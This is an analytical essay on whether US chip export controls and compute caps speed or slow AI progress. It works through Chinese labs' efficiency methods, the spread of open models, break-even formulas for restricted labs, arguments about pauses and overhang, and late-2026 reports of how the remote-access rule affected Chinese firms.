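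Companies that adopt these methods also improve them. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token at a time, an idea Meta's researchers had already published. The extra predictions can serve as a quick draft that the full model then checks. Nvidia changed the training so that longer drafts stay accurate. In its tests, the full model accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek's R1. Routing was unstable in Arcee's largest model, so its engineers replaced DeepSeek's balancing rule with a smoother one of their own. Companies constantly build on each other's methods in this way, and export controls are responsible only for the steps that the chip shortage caused.

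### How much adopters gain

Unusually, Upstage measured how much its new design reduced the training tokens needed. Three quarters of the layers in Solar Open 2 use an extended version of Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. Upstage tested each change on a model with 10 billion parameters. Switching to this kind of attention and dropping the usual signals about each token's position together let the model reach the same prediction error with 82.6 percent of the training tokens. Three smaller changes saved about 3, 1.5 and 1 percent. If these savings multiply, the new design needs about 78 percent of the tokens, a 1.28-fold gain in efficiency.

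The gain looks far bigger on a test of general knowledge, where the new design reached a score of 0.55 after 210 billion tokens and the old one needed 671 billion, or 3.2 times as many. On a test of common sense, the ratio was 1.8. Small differences in prediction error can produce large differences in test scores, so a selective choice of test can usually make a method look very valuable. Only part of the gain is due to Moonshot's method, because Upstage combined it with several others.

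Open models also spread when other developers use them to produce training data. Nvidia had DeepSeek's models write the answers to about 3.7 million mathematics exercises to train its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, and it used models from three other Chinese companies, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax, for other tasks. This saved Nvidia the work of building its own models to write the answers. But Nvidia also used an open model from OpenAI to write solutions to programming problems, so it had at least one alternative to Chinese models for some of this work.

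### What the closed labs use

OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4's in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Methods from closed labs now reach others mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and researchers elsewhere who discover the same thing. Methods can easily go the other way, since any engineer at OpenAI or Google can read DeepSeek's papers and test the ideas on far more chips than DeepSeek has. Because closed labs publish so little, the lack of public evidence that they use Chinese methods is weak evidence that they don't.

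In January 2025, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek, in building its reasoning model, had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that the low cost of DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly in line with the existing trend. But he also credited V3 with real innovations in managing the key-value cache and in taking mixture of experts further than before. Both companies had investors to reassure, and outsiders can't check which methods they already had in private.

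Closed labs sometimes release models that offer some evidence of the methods they use internally. In 2025 xAI published the parameters of Grok 2.5, its main commercial model of the year before. It has eight large experts, an older approach than DeepSeek's many small ones, so xAI probably had no secret equivalent of DeepSeek's design in 2024. OpenAI's open models of August 2025 don't use latent attention and have relatively few, large experts. They are weaker evidence, because Raschka thinks OpenAI designed them specially for open release.

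Research papers and patents also provide partial evidence. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often name Chinese models in the titles or abstracts of their papers, though somewhat less often than American ones. US patents hardly ever mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave them out for legal and political reasons, which seems plausible. Researchers who mention Qwen in a paper may only have used it as a test subject, so the mention doesn't show that Qwen's methods went into a product.

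### More labs can reach a capability, and the largest can go further

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can train better models on the same budget. This includes the developer with the biggest budget, which is usually the first to discover new capabilities.

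Suppose a large lab has 600 units of effective compute and a small one has 100. A new method that makes both three times as efficient gives them 1,800 and 300. The large lab still has six times as much as the small one, but both can do more. The small lab can now reach a capability that takes 250 units, which the large lab could already reach, and the large lab becomes the first in the world to reach one that takes 1,500.

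The result changes if the large lab already had the method or has less use for it.

| Case | Large lab | Small lab | Large lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method is new to both | 600 → 1,800 | 100 → 300 | Sixfold → sixfold |
| The large lab already used it in secret | 1,800 → 1,800 | 100 → 300 | 18-fold → sixfold |
| It helps the large lab only half as much | 600 → 900 | 100 → 300 | Sixfold → threefold |

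Lin and Heim reassure American readers that the leading labs may already have had the methods Chinese labs find, and that they can use those methods to build stronger models. For any one method, these reassurances have opposite implications. If American labs already had it, their lead shrinks when a Chinese lab finds it too, and the frontier doesn't move. If they lacked it, they keep their lead and the frontier advances.

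Even if the ratio of effective compute between two labs stays constant, the leader's advantage in usefulness may shrink, because the benefits of more compute may run out. According to a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), they diminish so much that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the best ones. Suppose a model's score on some task is 100 − 1,000/E, where E is effective compute. The large lab in the first row then goes from 98.3 to 99.4 and the small one from 90 to 96.7, so the gap shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.8. Pilz and colleagues describe the same effect and give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which computers could do with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s. They add that a tiny advantage can still be worth a lot where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading. They also note that the biggest developers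 have raised their spending faster than others.

The access effect is clear with open models, which users can download without paying for training. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the US Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Companies like Airbnb get cheaper AI even if nothing changes at the frontier. If global progress is measured by how many people can use good AI, this may be the most important effect of Chinese openness. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that getting models into wide use now matters, as well as building the best one.

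### Does cheaper AI increase spending on compute?

When DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, many investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips. Whether they do depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Let ε be the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If a method makes compute three times as productive and the saving reaches users, use is multiplied by 3^ε and the compute needed by

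3^(ε − 1).

If ε is 1.5, people use 5.2 times as much AI as before and developers need 1.7 times as much compute. If ε is 0.5, people use only 1.7 times as much AI and developers need 42 percent less compute.

Spending has risen steeply since then. Chan reports that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in total in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Nvidia's chips were also in short supply in 2026, which suggests that efficient models had not made chips less valuable.

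This rules out a collapse in demand, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Microsoft announced its $80 billion plan before R1 appeared, and AI agents, which use a lot of compute, became much more capable over the same period. Chinese methods also account for only part of the fall in prices. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Jin and colleagues cite, before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Still, Amodei's essay gives a good reason to expect more spending. Smarter models are so valuable that companies put their savings back into training, limited only by their budgets.

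If that is right, it creates a problem for the claim that scarcity leads to efficiency. In the calculation about a lab that loses half its compute, η measured how fast the benefits of effective compute diminish. If that lab could instead buy all the compute it wanted, ε would equal 1/η. An efficiency gain would then make the lab want more chips only if η is below 1, while a shortage strengthens its reason to look for efficiency only if η is above 1. So the two claims can't both hold for the same lab, though they can hold for different labs. A Chinese lab in a price war may mainly want to serve its customers with fewer chips, while an American lab racing for the frontier can use every chip it can get. In that case, methods developed in China because of the shortage would increase demand for compute in America.

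Higher demand for chips mostly raises prices at first, because supply can't grow quickly. Over several years, it gives chipmakers a reason to build factories, and the extra chips add to whatever the efficiency gain itself contributed.

### Do controls make labs more open or more secretive?

The world gains quickly from Chinese methods only because Chinese labs publish them. If the controls encourage publication, that supports the argument that restrictions speed progress. A lab short of chips can't serve users all over the world itself, which gives it a good reason to release models that they can run on their own hardware. Openness also attracts developers who build on and improve the models. Jin and colleagues argue that controls make open models more valuable to China, because Washington can't cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

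To test this, they counted how often, around the time of four US policy events between 2022 and 2024, programmers copied software repositories related to language models. Copying rose by 0.143 a week per repository in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. This fits the theory, but the test is weak. They had to guess each programmer's location from the time of day, and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the Chinese group probably includes many Europeans. One of the events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. Copying a repository is also evidence that people use open software, not that labs publish more of it.

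Chinese labs had other reasons to be open. The government was already encouraging open innovation in 2015. Alibaba, which can earn money from cloud computing even if it gives its models away, released more than 100 open models in its Qwen2.5 family in 2024. Companies that faced no chip controls, such as Meta and Mistral, released open models too. Many open developers are behind the leaders and have little to lose by giving away a model that few people would pay much for. The controls may still encourage openness indirectly, by keeping Chinese labs behind. But a Chinese lab that caught up would have the same reason for secrecy as OpenAI.

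Chinese developers showed little sign of a general retreat from openness in early 2026. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) picked out ten open releases from January and February, eight of them from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3 followed in the summer. President Xi Jinping also called for more open-source development at a conference in 2026. These developers could still become less open, because Moonshot and Z.ai used to keep some of their work closed, and DeepSeek now has outside investors who will eventually want a return.

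American labs became more guarded in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale, and American labs began to share information to prevent it, as Chan describes. Chatham House suggests that governments could also verify who uses advanced models through the cloud and limit what they may ask. Such rules would make it harder for Chinese labs to learn from American models, and Western developers would also lose out if Chinese labs then had less to publish. American labs were already secretive about their methods before this dispute, mostly because of competition. Some American organisations are becoming more open. Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra's parameters, training recipe and much of its data, and the US Department of Energy started a programme of open models for science. Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish open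 models, because people who build on them are likely to run them on its chips.

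## How much extra innovation would cancel the effect of a restriction?

A lab that loses five sixths of its compute needs six times the algorithmic efficiency to get back to where it was. If efficiency triples every year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, this takes about 1.6 years. But efficiency would have improved just as much without the restriction, so the lab still has only a sixth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. To cancel the restriction's effect, scarcity has to make efficiency grow faster than it would have anyway, and even a substantial acceleration takes years to make up for a loss this large.

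### The break-even calculation

Suppose a restriction divides a lab's compute by k. Efficiency would have grown g-fold a year without the restriction and grows h-fold a year with it. After t years, the lab's effective compute, as a share of what it would have been, is

(1/k) × (h/g)^t.

The lab breaks even when this share reaches 1, which happens after

t = ln k / ln(h/g) years.

If k is 6 and scarcity raises the yearly gain from threefold to fourfold, the lab breaks even after about 6.2 years. The table gives the years to break even for other cases, all assuming a threefold yearly gain without the restriction.

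| Yearly gain under the restriction | Half of compute lost | Five sixths lost | Nine tenths lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold or less | Never | Never | Never |
| 3.5-fold | 4.5 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
| 4-fold | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The time a lab needs to make up a loss depends only on the ratio of its yearly gain under the restriction (h) to the usual yearly gain (g). A lab whose yearly gain rises by a third needs 6.2 years to make up a sixfold loss, whether the usual gain is threefold or 1.6-fold. A general speed-up in AI research therefore doesn't by itself help the lab make up the loss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. If efficiency gains everywhere came twice as fast, rising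 from threefold to ninefold a year, the lab would return to its old level in ten months, but it would still have only a sixth of the effective compute it would have had without the restriction.

Breaking even also doesn't make up for the years the lab spent behind. If each doubling of effective compute is equally valuable in any year, the lab in the 6.2-year case needs another 6.2 years after breaking even before its later gains equal its earlier losses.

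A sixfold loss may be too high an estimate for Chinese labs before the latest rules. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that US controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together these produce a gap of more than sixfold, but only the 1.6-fold price difference comes directly from the controls. A lab with a fourfold yearly gain instead of a threefold one could make up for that difference in about 20 months. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely, in which case the controls caused more than a 1.6-fold loss.

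Smuggling also reduced the loss. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

### When scarcity slows research

The break-even formula treats h as a free choice, but a lab with less compute can run fewer experiments. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. These rough figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

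If the same relationship holds for a sixfold loss, the restricted lab does research at about 40 percent of its former speed, and its yearly efficiency gain falls from threefold to about 1.6-fold. Scarcity would have to make its research 2.5 times as productive to restore the threefold gain, and more than three times as productive to reach a fourfold gain. If productivity didn't change, after two years the lab would have less than 5 percent of the effective compute it could have had without the restriction.

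Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give experiments an even larger role. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at a rate proportional to

A^(1 − β) × X^λ,

where X is the compute used for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much more a lab learns from additional experiments. If X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of algorithms too.

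They apply the model to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time therefore arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

The model also implies that the effect of a single permanent cut in compute grows over time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which implies a λ/β of about 0.9 if compute grows fourfold a year. A lab whose compute is permanently cut to a sixth would then eventually have algorithms about five times less efficient, so its effective compute would be about thirty times lower. This is close to a worst case, because the model assumes that extra researchers can't make up for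 missing experiments and that the lab can't copy anyone else's methods. The model's main empirical test, on the Llama and Qwen model families, supports the link between training compute and task length but not these assumptions about research.

A simulation in *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* gives a result between these extremes. In it, a company cuts its compute for experiments, AI researchers and training to a tenth. The company keeps its best model, so its capabilities don't fall, but progress initially slows tenfold. Progress then partly recovers because better software makes each remaining chip more useful. The company takes about six times as long to get between the same two milestones as it would have with its compute frozen at the original level, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. The simulation leaves out any extra inventiveness that scarcity might prompt,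 so its result is the slowdown that such inventiveness would have to overcome.

### Limits that apply only to followers

Chip controls on China don't reduce the leading American labs' compute, so extra innovation doesn't have to offset a loss at the frontier. The frontier advances faster if Chinese labs share more useful ideas than they would have shared if they had more chips.

This condition is much easier to meet than breaking even, but the gain may be small. Suppose that, without controls, ideas from Chinese labs would have raised the leaders' efficiency by 5 percent a year on top of their own progress. If scarcity raises this to 8 percent, the leaders have about 15 percent more effective compute after five years. If their effective compute triples every year, they then reach each new capability about seven weeks sooner. If scarcity instead lowers the contribution to 3 percent, because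 Chinese labs can test fewer ideas, the leaders reach each capability about a month later than they would have without controls. These percentages include only ideas that the leaders can use and didn't already have.

### Limits that apply to the leaders

A cap on the leading labs reduces the frontier's compute from the first day. If it halves their compute and raises the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold, the frontier takes 2.4 years to catch up to where it would have been without the cap. If the cap covers everyone, no other lab can combine the new methods with more chips in the meantime.

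*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute for research that makes AI more capable, compared with 64 percent at an example company in the proposal. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development) by a year. Such a cap would speed up progress overall only if the scarcity of compute led to innovations that produced more than a year of additional progress.

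Limits on leading labs can also slow the labs behind them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

Developers that face no restriction can catch up with a leader that pauses. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calculates how long this would take if the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months. A developer with 10 percent of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lasting pause, but it doesn't mean that the pause sped AI up, because the follower has only reached the point where the leader stopped. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during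 a pause that reduces research and experiments, although AI that does research could counteract this.

A restriction could speed up the leading labs without inducing any innovation if it prevented mistakes that delay them. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might be just as fast overall. This is plausible for a mild limit, but much less so for one that removes most of a lab's research compute, because the lab would have to avoid years of setbacks to make up for the lost compute.

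Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to limit both the leaders in AI and their followers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause but proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) projects that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With both policies in place, the ideas Chinese labs share would speed up the frontier overall only if they saved more time than the waiting period added.

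### Pauses and the jump afterwards

Some critics of pauses argue that progress accumulates while labs wait and then arrives all at once. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, describes how this could happen with a six-month ban on training models above a certain capability. During the ban, chipmakers keep improving their chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When it ends, the same money buys a larger training run, and each operation in that run achieves more. Companies also invest more because they expect better results. Capabilities then "snap back", rising faster than they would have without the ban.

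Fast growth after a pause can be catch-up rather than a net gain. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If a one-year pause doesn't affect chips or algorithms, labs can make a twelvefold jump when it ends, which puts them where they would have been without it. If efficiency only doubles during the pause and the compute they can use only triples, they jump sixfold and remain a factor of two behind. The world moves ahead of schedule only if the pause leads to enough additional progress to take the jump beyond twelvefold. felipecalerof expects capabilities to return only part of the way to their old path.

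AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a jump in AI progress. First, governments must lift the limit suddenly, or labs must find a way around it. Second, labs must be able to catch up on the progress they missed. A cap that rises gradually fails the first condition, which is one reason felipecalerof prefers it to a pause.

Several feedback loops make the second condition hard to meet, because a paused lab gives up part of the benefit of each. A lab learns from each large training run how to do the next, so a run with 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had already done one with 10^27. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and data from users. They help with the research itself, which matters much more now than it used to. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

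A stronger version of the pile-up argument adds induced innovation. Labs that get more chips every year may neglect savings that are hard to find, and a pause would give them a reason to look. If those savings also worked at large scale, labs could end up ahead once they got their compute back. AI Impacts doubts that labs swap compute for algorithmic work this easily. Engineers who specialise in large training runs may not be good at inventing algorithms, and money isn't what limits that work. It is also hard to explain why labs hadn't already made much more algorithmic progress if they could have, a question economists also asked Porter about factories.

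Short delays probably matter little either way if research continues. Lifland projects that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. So labs can recover nearly all of a brief delay, which supports the idea of a snapback but not the claim that a delay leaves AI further ahead.

### Rhodium's two policies

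Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios show how much extra innovation China might need to cancel the effect of tighter restrictions. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its limits on smuggling and rented compute and withdraws the licences for H200 chips. In the looser one, Chinese firms can rent chips from large American cloud companies. The American lead in 2027 is twelvefold in the strict scenario and sevenfold in the looser one.

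If total American compute is about the same in both scenarios at their end point, dividing the American lead under strict enforcement by the lead under loose enforcement gives the factor by which strict enforcement reduces China's compute. To compensate, Chinese labs would need to raise their efficiency by the same factor, beyond the gains they would have made anyway. The last column gives the total yearly gain they would need to do this by 2030, if they had three years and would otherwise have gained threefold a year.

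| Chinese chip production | Strict lead in 2030 | Loose lead in 2030 | Extra efficiency needed | Yearly gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak under both policies | 17× | 5× | 3.4× | 4.5-fold |
| Strong under both policies | 5× | 3× | 1.7× | 3.6-fold |
| Strong only under strict enforcement | 5× | 5× | None | 3-fold |

If production is weak regardless of US policy, Chinese labs would need an acceleration that nobody has clearly observed so far to cancel the effect of a restriction. If production is strong regardless of US policy, a smaller acceleration would be enough, but they would have to sustain it for three years with less compute for experiments.

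These are national totals and don't show how much compute any one lab has. A government could concentrate scarce chips in one or two labs, which would reduce the loss at the frontier of Chinese AI and increase it everywhere else. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation.

### Chinese labs in November 2026

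The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November is an early test of what happens when a restriction tightens. Data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). If the firms lost all of it, they would need to become 1.4 times as efficient to make up the loss, which would take about four months if efficiency tripled each year. But they would also lose the growth they had expected. One forecast made before the rule was that this overseas compute would nearly triple during 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

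The first reports describe only losses. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans. Smaller AI companies are more exposed because they own fewer chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, says that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia's chips through data centres abroad and used those chips to train K3. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If a company like Moonshot lost four fifths of its compute, it would need about a year and a half of normal efficiency gains to make up the loss.

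Scarcity can also reduce effort. A researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training. One person's account isn't strong evidence, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity induced innovation.

According to Parekh, the warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind comes from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, before the new rule. Researchers there thought the gap, then three to six months, could widen to nine if American labs completely stopped them from distilling American models. The figure is a forecast about distillation, not a measured effect of losing chips. Losing chips may make the loss of distillation worse, because a lab that can't copy a stronger model's answers needs more compute to produce good training data itself.

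Beijing also caused part of the shortage. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, as Kok and colleagues describe. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in mid-November. The company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, but the American rule stayed in place.

None of this can show what the rule will do in the long run. Labs lose compute within weeks, while new algorithms take months or years and new chip factories take even longer, so both sides of the debate should expect bad news in the first month.

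### When losses could turn into gains

A restriction that slows progress at first can speed it up later if the restricted side then grows faster than it would have without the restriction. The faster growth can come from chips as well as algorithms. If scarcity multiplies the yearly growth factors of algorithmic efficiency and compute by 1.1 each, effective compute grows 21 percent a year relative to its old path, and the lab makes up a sixfold loss in a little over nine years.

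The faster growth also has to last. If scarcity raises the yearly gain from threefold to fourfold for only three years, the extra gain totals a factor of 2.4. That makes up for losing half the lab's compute, but never for losing five sixths. After the American Civil War and after China lifted its rare-earth quotas, inventors soon lost interest in the scarce input. A restriction that stays in force avoids this, but governments tend to tighten such restrictions. In the fourfold case, each new rule that halves a lab's compute delays the crossing point by 2.4 years.

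The point at which extra innovation would cancel the effect of restrictions on China probably depends most on Chinese chip production. If production is strong under both strict and loose enforcement, Rhodium projects that the American lead will fall at almost the same rate from 2027 to 2030 under either policy. China would have about 40 percent less compute under strict enforcement in both years, so it wouldn't catch up to the level it would reach under loose enforcement. The two levels would be equal in 2030 only if production were weak under loose enforcement and strict enforcement made it strong.

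In the short run, extra innovation seems unlikely to cancel the effect of stricter chip controls. SMIC is already working at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Stricter controls would send more customers to factories that already can't meet demand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, they would provide only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, down from 5 percent in 2025. More demand could still pay for new factories and better Chinese equipment, but these would offset the controls only if they produced chips that China would not have made under looser rules.
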